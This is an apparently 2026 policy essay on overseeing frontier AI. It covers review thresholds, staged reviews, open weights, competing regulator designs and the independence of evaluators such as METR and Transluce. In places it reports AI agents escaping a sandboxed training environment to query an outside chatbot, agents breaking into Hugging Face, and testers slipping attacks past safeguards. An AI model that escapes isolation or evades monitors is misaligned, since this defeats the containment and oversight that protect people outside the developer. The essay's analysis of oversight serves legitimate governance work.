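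Adding this computation to the legal count would make little difference. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 10¹² operations for the hypothetical model, so 10,000 copies producing 10 million tokens each would use about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold. But that many copies working together might solve problems that one copy can't, and the developer can't know in advance how many copies its customers will run.

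### Using what a model can do

A rule can instead apply to models with a dangerous skill. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works this way. If a model reaches the "High" level for a skill, OpenAI must reduce the risks before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Someone has to test a model before anyone can know whether it needs outside review. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on September 1, two days before it released the model. If a legal duty to submit the model for review had begun only with that confirmation, an outside reviewer would have had two days. It would make more sense for the duty to begin when the developer has good reason to suspect that a model will reach the threshold,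 which would also remove any advantage from testing late.

A government would need to write its own definitions of these levels, because a statute that borrowed a company's levels would change whenever the company changed them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, after Astra approached the Critical threshold.

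OpenAI has since proposed a measure between computation and dangerous skills. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan for common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Developers can measure perplexity during training, and it would reveal a better model even if a more efficient method had trained it with less computation. But predicting text well isn't dangerous in itself, companies would all have to measure perplexity on the same text, and OpenAI hasn't settled the threshold.

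Finally, an official can name the models, as the NSA director does for the voluntary federal review. This is the best way to catch exceptions, such as a small model trained on data about viruses with far less computation than any threshold. It is also the easiest to abuse, since an official could single out a company the administration dislikes. Requiring the official to explain the choice in writing, with reasons a court could review, would reduce that risk.

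These methods work better together. With a computation threshold, developers can know early that they should expect a review. A short set of skill tests can then rule out the plainly harmless models, and officials can add the few dangerous ones that fall below the threshold.

### When could a tester look?

An early review can prevent more harm, but it has less evidence to go on.

| Moment of review | What a tester could see | Harms already possible |
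|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Training plans, security, and results from smaller or earlier models | None from this model |
| **Before internal use** | The trained model in isolation, and records of its behavior during training | Break-ins during training and testing; theft of the model |
| **Before access for selected partners** | A nearly final model with its safeguards, and records of how staff used it | Damage to the company's systems or, over the internet, to other people's; leaks of dangerous discoveries |
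| **Before public release** | The final model and safeguards, and the partners' experience | The same, plus misuse or accidents at the partners |
| **Before publishing the weights** | The model without safeguards and after extra training by the testers | The same, plus public misuse if the model is already on sale |
| **After a large update** | The old and new versions side by side, and records of real use | Anything the old version could do, for all its users |

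A review before training can check whether the computers are secure and whether someone will monitor the training, but it can't determine whether the model will be dangerous, because the model doesn't exist yet. Smaller training runs can give some warning of that. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

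One approval at the start of training would not be enough, because a model gains skills as it trains. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and whatever scores well is reinforced. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

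### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI published that argument during a pause in its own training. On September 20, an agent was working on an information-search training task in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. A network configuration mistake let the agent send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours.

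OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. The agent did no known harm, but it had crossed the barrier meant to protect everyone outside the company. A review scheduled for the month before release would have come too late. In the Hugging Face case, there would have been no such review, because the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

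Research can also involve more powerful setups than customers ever use. OpenAI gives the example of the 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Researchers also often run models that haven't finished their safety training. These models take a huge number of actions, and nobody checks each one.

### Reviews at three stages

On November 18, OpenAI explained its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The approach divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

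During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. It trains frontier models without internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face break-in in July, but stopping a model quickly still depends on someone giving the order promptly.

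Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The review before internal deployment tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alarms the model set off during internal use.

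This order is sensible for a regulator too, but OpenAI still controls the decisions. A group of its leaders advises on safeguards, management can reject the advice, and a board committee supervises. A regulator could keep the stages and add an outside examiner to each review, with most of the work at the second and third stages.

### Should internal use need approval?

A rule that covered only public release would give companies a reason not to release their best models. Some people already want companies to withhold these models for safety reasons. Companies could keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built with them, for example in science or mathematics, as Mills reported. Under such a rule, they could earn money from these models without outside review.

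Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The events of 2026 support this. An internal model could also help build a successor with the same faults.

Companies have applied their own rules less fully to internal models. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that its process for assessing the risks covered by Californian and European law applied to released models. The framework applied that process to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they might get around oversight.

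Reviewing internal use is harder than reviewing a release, though. Developers produce many experimental versions, and requiring permission for each would stop research. A more practical rule would require a review when a frontier model leaves isolation, or when a company first uses it to develop the next one. Lorica finds an evaluation before the second step practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own judgment would be enough.

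Lorica gives less support to proposals that would make companies let the public use a model for three to nine months before using it for internal research. A model's conversations with customers may reveal little about what it would do with access to a company's training systems. The proposals would also expose the public to a model first to protect the company that built it.

Even a good test before internal use will miss some problems. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed unwanted behavior that appeared once staff began using the model. Because only a limited group had access and OpenAI was monitoring them, it could stop, write new tests based on that behavior, improve the safeguards and start again. An examiner could approve a model for a small group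 of staff first and review the records of their use before approving wider use.

### Reviewing updates

Under its European commitments, OpenAI reviews the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if connecting the model to other systems raises the risk.

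The second condition matters more than a fixed schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, so a review every six months could have missed the newer model. But requiring a full review of every minor repair would discourage companies from fixing faults.

A regulator could require a short set of automatic tests after every update and a full review only if the results exceeded a limit set in advance, much as the FDA lets makers of medical software plan their changes. Giving a model new access should also count as an update, because a model that gains the ability to make payments can do new kinds of damage even if its weights haven't changed.

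### The problem of open weights

The case for a review is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Testers should remove the safeguards and train the model further, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

Opponents reply that an American rule would stop only American developers. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that China's AI industry relies heavily on open weights, and Americans can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. If the Chinese model is just as capable, a US ban on publishing the American one protects nobody. Americans would also lose the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission and let a hospital run one without sending patients' records to another company.

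The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the foreign models are. If an equally dangerous model is already available to download, blocking another one achieves little. If the nearest equivalent is six months away, a delay could give defenders up to six months to repair their systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI may help defenders more than attackers for a short time. OpenAI makes most of its money from models it keeps on its own servers, so it has a commercial interest in rules that burden open models, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

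A reviewer could assess how much danger a new model would add beyond that of models people can already download. This would avoid pointless bans, but American and Chinese developers could then take turns releasing slightly more dangerous models, and the total danger would keep growing. The reviewer would therefore also need a fixed upper limit on danger, which would restrict only American developers unless China adopted a similar one.

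Falling prices may reduce the demand for foreign models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argued that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are becoming much cheaper to run. Tabarrok seems to have meant the threat of competition. Lower prices may keep businesses with American services, but criminals may still download open models to avoid safeguards.

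A developer could also offer a model on its own servers for three to nine months before publishing the weights. Such a period of public use makes more sense as a condition for this kind of release than for internal research, because the customers would include some of the people who might later misuse the weights. The company could see what they tried, and could still withdraw the model if its safeguards turned out to be hiding a serious danger.

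American law can also reach some companies that run foreign models. OpenAI's October paper proposes security duties for firms that host models or offer them to customers, as well as for developers. Congress could go further and bar American data centers from hosting a dangerous foreign model that nobody had reviewed. This would affect most businesses, which rent their computing power, but not a criminal group that ran the model on its own machines or on machines rented abroad.

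## What could an independent oversight body look like?

Most American proposals for overseeing frontier AI follow one of six designs. The designs differ in who sets the safety standard, who runs the tests, who pays, who can stop a release and who hears a company's appeal. These differences become important when a company and its testers disagree.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Friday. On Tuesday, outside testers report that a skilled attacker could get past its safeguards and use it to break into company networks. The developer replies that its monitoring system, which was off during the tests, would have caught the attacker within minutes. Repeating the test with monitoring on would take two weeks, so nobody can know by Friday who is right. Whether the model is released that day depends on whether the law allows release by default and who can override that default.

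### A federal agency that approves models

In the full version of an FDA for AI, a federal agency would write the standard, review the developer's evidence and run some tests of its own. Developers would probably pay for this through fees, as drug companies do. No model could go on sale until the agency approved it, and a developer that disagreed could appeal within the agency and then sue. The Friday launch would not happen, because the developer would have to prove that its monitoring works and hasn't yet. A lawsuit would probably take longer than two weeks, so repeating the test would be the developer's quickest way to market.

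The nearest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over whatever the department needed, including a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the minimum fine is a little under 4% of daily revenue.

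The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has people and buildings suited to secret work. Its testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and the department would bring in outside assessors where feasible. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no minimum test result that a model must achieve before release. It bars a release if the developer hasn't cooperated, whatever the test results.

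The developer could therefore launch on Friday if it had handed over everything the department had asked for. But an official who wanted more time could ask for the monitoring records on Thursday, and the developer could not lawfully launch until it supplied them. The official could thus use a power to collect information to block a launch, without having to meet any standard for doing so. The bill has no appeals procedure, so the developer would have to rely on general administrative law to challenge this.

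Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, similarly argued that the demand for information, backed by a penalty, would amount to regulation in practice and was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". The sponsors clearly expect the program to lead to further oversight, since the bill would require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days of enactment, including any licensing requirements. The program could take 90 days to set up, so the recommendation might rest on only nine months of tests. The program would also develop options, including nationalization, for use if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill provides no new money for it.

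One strength of the bill is that the duty to cooperate begins when a developer takes steps to start training, so the department could ask for a model that the company used only internally. The definitions are weaker. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which arguably covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200. Such a broad definition would do little harm while the department only collected data, but it would be a poor basis for refusing a license. The computing threshold could also go out of date, because the secretary could change it only if Congress approved the change by joint resolution.

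### Mandatory testing by a federal center

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed mandatory outside testing in June 2026, eight days apart, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model does badly.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make CAISI (now CAISSI) permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once the center was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. The center would develop the methods, test each model together with its safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block a release. After an evaluation, the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to launch. Taxpayers would pay for these evaluations, while large developers would hire their own auditors once a year.

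The Friday launch would go ahead, but customers could read the testers' warning and wait. Criminals could also read it, so the published version would have to leave out how the testers got past the safeguards. The blueprint describes no appeals procedure. The developer would have no order to appeal, but it might want to contest a finding it considered wrong before the center's report drove customers away.

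OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if the center missed a legal deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the test would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to finish on time. Suppose the center had two teams, each team took 30 days to evaluate one model, and the deadline was also 30 days. If three developers submitted models in the same week, one could release its model untested. This could happen often, because competitors tend to release models close together.

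The deadline has a sensible purpose, since an understaffed agency could otherwise delay every model in the country. The American drug law of 1938 had a similar rule, but it also let officials refuse a drug before the deadline, whereas OpenAI's center could never refuse a model.

The blueprint would put pressure on developers in two other ways. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation. But a model that did badly would still have gone through one, so this rule alone might not stop agencies from using it. Developers would also remain liable for severe harm. Khan considers liability the part that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

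In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Outside testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei earlier supported only transparency rules because he thought laws written in 2023 or 2024 might miss the real dangers, but he now thinks Mythos and other recent models have made those dangers clear.

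The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if they earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would bring in well-funded startups whose revenue is below the threshold.

Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, work with its most capable models, question its staff, and then publish its own view of the risks. It would have to protect trade secrets and security information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had treated it. Anthropic suggests that companies might pay evaluators through a pooled fund, and that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

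Anthropic then gives lawmakers a set of options for blocking dangerous models. In one, a government agency could act only if it found one of four problems:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

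The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for these remedies, while allowing emergency orders that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. The developer could ask for fast judicial review.

In the Friday dispute, the testers' report might give the agency grounds to act even if nobody could say who was right. If three days were too few to check the monitoring, the testers could say so in their report. This would give developers a good reason to begin outside testing early. Without such a rule, a developer could benefit from starting late because the testers would have less time to find problems.

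Anthropic's document is less clear than Amodei's essay about when testing must happen. Amodei wants to stop models that fail. The document requires developers to engage evaluators "regularly" and publish general risk reports every six months, but it doesn't plainly require an outside evaluation before each launch. The ban it describes also applies to the developer's further models, so a law that copied this wording might let the Friday model go on sale and then hold back the next one.

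### An industry-funded regulator

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It makes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for insider trading and manipulation, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees.

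FINRA's authority comes from federal law. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can't simply stay in that business. To add a rule, FINRA generally files a proposal with the SEC, which asks for public comments and can reject it. If FINRA punishes a broker, the broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

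The SEC's role also matters for constitutional reasons. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without government review. A developer might make the same argument against a private body that blocked a launch. If Congress created such a body, it would be legally safer to let a federal agency review urgent decisions within days.

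In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a Standards Body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, because testing requires expensive computers and people who could earn high salaries elsewhere. The body would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. It would classify models as frontier models by their scores on a changing set of benchmarks. This would avoid relying on an outdated computing threshold, but someone would have to run the benchmarks on a model before anyone knew whether it needed a review.

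At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones without the companies' help. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Competitors that agreed to slow down could face antitrust claims, so they would probably want Congress to authorize the slowdown.

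During the voluntary stage, the developer in the example could listen to the testers and still launch on Friday, but at the mandatory stage it would have to wait until the model passed. Hassabis doesn't describe an appeals process, and copying FINRA's would not help much with a deadline three days away. FINRA mostly disciplines firms for what they have already done, so its procedures can take months without keeping a product off the market.

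The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an AI standards body would attract foreign spies, a problem FINRA has never faced. The body would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, along with evidence of what those models could do to an enemy's computers. Tight secrecy would protect its findings but could make it depend on the intelligence agencies. The Council also wants to separate the people who define safety from those who test for it, and to fund the definitions without money from AI companies.

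Many executives liked the proposal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Fortune (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis basically agreed on a rough framework, including a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. They agreed about outside testing, but OpenAI's blueprint had ruled out a federal veto only six weeks earlier, so the apparent agreement did not cover the most important question, whether a regulator could block a release.

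Hassabis said talks with the administration were going well and that he hoped to have the body working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after the proposal appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By early December, Congress had not created such a body, and the federal review of new models still relied on Executive Order 14409. An executive order could set up a voluntary standards body, but it could not by itself give it FINRA's two main advantages, compulsory membership and the legal power to punish members.

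### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system called regulatory markets. The government decides what result it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company must hire one of them. The private regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government can take away the license of any that fail.

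For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on road tests, and after a few years the crash statistics would show which worked better. This comparison is harder to make for catastrophes, because there would be so few. Suppose companies with a lax regulator face a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and those with a strict one face a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a perfect record, compared with 99% for the strict one. The government would need to inspect the regulators' work instead of waiting for the results.

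An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have had the attorney general choose private verifiers to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was voluntary, so the developer in the example could launch on Friday without a certificate but would not get the legal defense. A developer with a certificate would have that defense even if the verifier had made a mistake, which could leave victims to cover their own losses.

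The federal bills of 2026 would have made private verification compulsory for the largest developers. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit developers and look for critical safety incidents. A developer that failed to report a hazard these organizations found would have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If a developer hid one hazard for 30 days and a court counted that as a single violation, the penalty would be $1 million, compared with at least $30 million under the daily fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

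In July, the FRONTIER Act moved the licensing power to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) said this official would also receive incident reports and set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. A developer could therefore no longer satisfy a verifier just by following a weak framework it wrote itself.

The July bill would not have automatically stopped the Friday launch. The commerce secretary could have tried to suspend the model under the bill's emergency power, but a disputed safeguard test would have been weak evidence that a catastrophe was imminent. Outside emergencies, the bill would have given officials little power to act in an ordinary disagreement.

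### A Commerce Department office that assigns the testers

Under Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, an office in the Commerce Department would assign evaluators to developers and could order corrections. Developers would no longer choose who examined their models, so evaluators would have less reason to fear losing the next contract over an unwelcome report.

If the oversight office and a developer disagree about a new model's hacking risk, the power to order corrections could be more useful than a veto. Most people who want the model don't plan to use it for hacking. If the office could limit its order to that risk, it could require the developer to offer advanced cybersecurity features only to security firms whose identity the developer had checked. The rest of the model could go on sale on time. The two sides could then repeat the test, and the developer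 could extend the features to everyone if its monitoring worked.

This compromise depends on whether the safeguards can separate dangerous requests from ordinary programming. If the testers got past them by disguising an attack as routine work, limiting the cybersecurity features might achieve little. The office would need experts who could judge this within three days and the power to enforce its orders before the launch, because fixing the model on Monday would not undo an attack made over the weekend.

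The office would also be open to political pressure, as CAISI is, because both belong to the Commerce Department. Letting the assigned evaluator publish its findings would help, because outsiders could then see whether the office had ignored or exaggerated a warning.

### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November policy proposal, would place federal examiners inside AI companies and rate models on a common hazard scale. The United States already supervises banks in a similar way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round. Federal examiners rate banks on a common scale from 1 to 5, and national banks pay for their supervision through regular fees.

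A common scale would make companies' safety reports easier to compare, because each company now defines its own levels of danger. The government could also set safeguards for each level that apply to every company. For example, a model at level 3 might need monitoring, while one at level 4 might also need an outside test before staff could use it for ordinary work. Companies and examiners would still argue about which level a model belonged to, but they would be using the same definitions.

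The main advantage of resident examiners is that they could learn about a problem long before launch. An examiner who had watched the developer build its monitoring system might have asked for a joint test a month earlier, which might have prevented the Friday dispute. Examiners could also check how a company contained its models during training, which the testers in the example never see. A federal examiner would have a legal right to be on site, unlike METR's researchers at Anthropic, who are there by the company's choice.

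Access alone wouldn't let an examiner stop anything, so Congress would have to decide what happens when an examiner objects. In urgent cases, bank regulators can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside. An AI regulator with a similar power could stop the Friday launch, and a judge could review the decision the following week. AI companies would be harder to judge than banks in one respect. Bank examiners can often compare a bank's losses with those of thousands of other banks, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their worst possible failures haven't happened.

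The small number of companies makes the idea more practical. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier laboratories. Even 20 examiners at each would be only 100 people. Khan also suggests that having the government assess the laboratories might be faster and more independent than building a new private industry to do it. However, government examiners would need rare skills, and the companies they examined could offer them much higher salaries.

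### When nobody knows who is right

None of these bodies could find out by Friday whether the monitoring works, so the best rule depends on how much harm a delay would cause and how often testers raise false alarms.

In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay cost the developer $600 million in sales, so a two-week delay would cost about $92 million. Suppose that, if the testers are right, releasing the model now would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $500 billion disaster, and that the second test would lead the developer to fix the problem. Waiting is then worth the cost if the testers are right more than about 18% of the time. It prevents $250 million in expected harm if they are right half the time, but only $50 million if they are right one time in ten.

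A short automatic delay is reasonable if the testers have a good record and the possible harm is very large. Congress could let a serious warning from testers postpone a launch for two weeks, after which the developer could go ahead unless the regulator won a court order. This would give the regulator time to gather evidence without letting it delay the model indefinitely. But testers would need to know that someone was tracking their false alarms, or they might issue a warning whenever they wanted more time.

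Another option is to release the model and shut it down if something goes wrong. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to do this, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. It would be a useful addition to any of the six designs, but it is a poor substitute for a decision before release. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break into the British test network, so an attack could be over before the department ordered a shutdown. A shutdown order also couldn't reach every copy of a model whose weights were public.

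The table separates some proposals that share a design but give officials different powers.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard? | Who tests? | Who pays? | Who can stop a release? | Who hears appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA-style approval agency** | The agency | The developer and the agency | Developers, through fees | The agency, by withholding approval | The agency, then the courts |
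| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | The Energy Department designs the tests; no pass mark | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | No new funding | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | No procedure in the bill |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | CAISSI | CAISSI, plus certified outside assessors | Taxpayers for CAISSI; developers for audits | Nobody but the developer | No procedure in the blueprint |
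| **Anthropic's framework** | Lawmakers and an agency | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Possibly an industry fund or the government | An agency or a court, depending on the option | The courts |
| **Hassabis's Standards Body** | The body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; later the body, through a required test | Not described; FINRA's cases go to the SEC, then the courts |
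| **Private verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act** | A Commerce Department official | Licensed private verifiers | Developers | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | The courts |
| **Commerce office in the November FRONTIER Act** | The Commerce Department | Evaluators the office assigns | Developers, in the July version | The office can order corrections; the July version added emergency suspension | The courts, in the July version |
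| **Resident examiners, if they worked as in banking** | The regulator, through a common scale | Federal examiners | Companies, through assessments | The regulator, by temporary order | The courts |

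## What makes an evaluator independent?

Most of these designs rely on an outside evaluator to test a company's models or check its practices. But an evaluator from outside the company may still depend on it for money, information or permission to publish. Six questions show how much:

- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- What may the evaluator see?
- How long does the evaluator have?
- What may the evaluator publish?
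- Who can dismiss the evaluator?

An evaluator needs both freedom from the developer's control and enough access to find problems. A university laboratory that paid for its own access to a public chatbot would owe the developer nothing, but it couldn't have discovered the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible weren't publicly available. An employee can see almost everything, but the company can fire her.

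### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR became the first evaluator to get what Anthropic calls employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues.

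METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which is funded mostly by donations. METR refuses funding from AI companies and gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. Over six months in 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, seven times CAISSI's annual budget. An evaluator with that much money from other sources can risk annoying a developer.

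METR depends on keeping its access to the companies it evaluates. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners at large banks, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

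Such a strict rule would be hard to apply to AI, because many of the people who can test frontier models have worked at a developer or know people who work at one. METR could instead keep individuals with close ties off particular assessments. But a dependence on the companies' goodwill affects the whole organization. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, including disputes over redactions.

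METR's first results from inside Anthropic suggest that it will contradict the company. Anthropic had reported on the risk that its models might dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is limited, but it concerns a threshold that Anthropic set for itself and has an interest in not having crossed.

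Readers can't check METR's reasoning very well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than it had described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

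### OpenAI's four assessors

In 2025, OpenAI had control over what its outside testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing. Results from unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results.

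On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to work inside the company. The agreements are better than the 2025 contracts but fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

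Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Its terms with OpenAI differ from METR's terms with Anthropic on nearly every question in the list.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses?** | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| **Who pays?** | METR's donors; companies supply free computing credit | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
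| **What may it see?** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| **How long does it have?** | Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
| **What may it publish?** | Its own assessments, with redactions | A report on released models only, with redactions |
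| **Who can end it?** | Anthropic | The pilot ends by itself; OpenAI decides on further access |

The most serious weakness in Transluce's terms is the limit on publication. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model unless OpenAI releases it. If Transluce found signs that an internal model might behave like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public. The committee is separate from OpenAI's management but is still part of the organization.

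Transluce can, however, report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree to sensible requests. Apollo Research has a similar right, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control of them.

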